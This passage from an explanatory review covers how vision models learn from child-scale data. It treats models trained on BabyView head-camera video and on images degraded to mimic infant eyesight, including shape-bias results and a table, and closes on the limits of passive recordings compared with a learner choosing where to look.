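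After training on BabyView, the model correctly picked the farther of two points more than 90% of the time. It outlined objects about as well as some systems trained on labelled pictures, though not as well as the best one. It was also nearly always right on most kinds of short physical prediction, such as what happens to an object when a hand moves the thing underneath it. The same design trained on about 7,000 hours of more varied video was only somewhat better overall. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well as the full BabyView version on most tasks, even when it was trained on each clip only once and in order of the child's age.

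The performance of another video model, V-JEPA2, fell much more with the change of data. The standard version was nearly perfect on most of the physical predictions, but a version trained on BabyView was not. How much a child-sized data set reduces a model's performance therefore depends heavily on the model's design. Aw and colleagues also built in the procedures for finding objects and judging depth. They suggest that evolution may give children something similar, in a form compact enough to fit through Zador's genomic bottleneck.

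These results show how much a machine can learn from a child's experience, but little about whether it learns as a child does. Aw and colleagues had few tests that children had also taken, so they used specialised vision systems to stand in for human performance. They report that the model made 80% of its eventual progress on depth within the first 5% of training, but needed 70% of training to get that far on outlining objects. They warn that this order partly reflects how hard each test was, and that comparing it with children's development would require giving the model and children the same tests.

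### Training pictures that mature like a child's eyesight

Putting one child's video in order of age made little difference in Aw and colleagues' study. But a camera takes equally clear pictures whatever the child's age, while a newborn sees a blurred image with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested whether this poor early vision makes a learner more human-like.

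In one study, researchers collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to alter a network's training pictures. The pictures started out blurred, without faint details or most of their colour, and improved as the network's simulated age increased. A comparison network trained on the same 1.5 million photographs at full quality throughout. Viewing that many photographs at one a second would take less than a month of waking life. Both networks were tested on full-quality pictures.

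The main test used pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Shape bias is the proportion of choices that follow the shape. Adults score about 0.96. The comparison network scored 0.34, and the network given the strongest version of the treatment scored 0.90. A network given a milder version scored 0.70 and recognised 65.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 63.0% for the comparison network. When abstract shapes were hidden in scenes, the network given the strongest version found the shape 36% of the time, and a comparison network found it 9% of the time.

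Lu and colleagues also applied the three changes in eyesight separately and in combination, using a version of intermediate strength.

| What improves with simulated age | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (full quality throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast mattered most, although earlier work had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that faint details are mostly texture, while an object's shape depends on strong contrasts. A network that cannot detect faint details has to rely on shape, and it keeps relying on shape once those details become visible.

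The order of the alterations also mattered. A network that got them in random order relied less on shape than one that got them in an order mimicking how children's eyesight improves with age. With text, by contrast, easy-to-hard orderings designed by people gave no consistent benefit. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues took their order from measurements of children, while BabyLM entrants had to guess what a child finds easy.

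The researchers tried up to 48 combinations of settings and chose the main versions partly for their high shape bias, so the scores on that test are less impressive. But they chose using a smaller set of pictures, and the same settings also worked on larger sets and with eight other network designs. The results on hidden shapes are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose the settings. Most of the shape-bias scores come from a single trained network for each version, so small differences between scores may not mean much.

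Lu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same photographs, so the kind that became more human-like did so without a smaller training set. Their results also suggest that the head-camera studies could be improved by degrading the recordings to match the child's eyesight at each age, which they propose as future work.

### Choosing where to look

A recording of what a child saw may not give a model the child's experience, because a child turns her head, picks things up and drops them to see what happens, while the model can only watch. Pandey, Wood and Wood acknowledge this limitation in their experiment, since chicks choose where to go and what to look at. These choices affect what a learner sees. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that infants' views of objects are more varied than their parents'.

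A child's head camera records the results of many of her choices. If she turns a cup over, the model gets footage of the bottom too. But she turned it over because of something she didn't know, and the model may have needed different footage. The camera also shows where her head was pointing, which is only a rough guide to where she was looking.

Researchers sometimes give models help that a child doesn't get. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only 138 of SAYCam's 478 hours for training, partly by removing clips in which a separate model found too little connection between the picture and the speech. A child has to work out for herself when people are talking about something she can see.

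The objection matters more when a model fails than when it succeeds. If a network learns to recognise a shape just by watching, the skill doesn't require choosing what to look at. But a network that fails may have failed because it had no choice. Warstadt and Bowman found the same difficulty with language models that lack a child's advantages. Choice clearly mattered in the games. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's directed exploration with random moves, it failed in many games that require several actions in the right order.

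Letting a machine choose where to go doesn't make it learn like an animal. Pak and colleagues' agents moved freely, but only 5% learned what 87% of the chicks learned. An agent must also seek out the right things, and limiting its experience doesn't make it do so.
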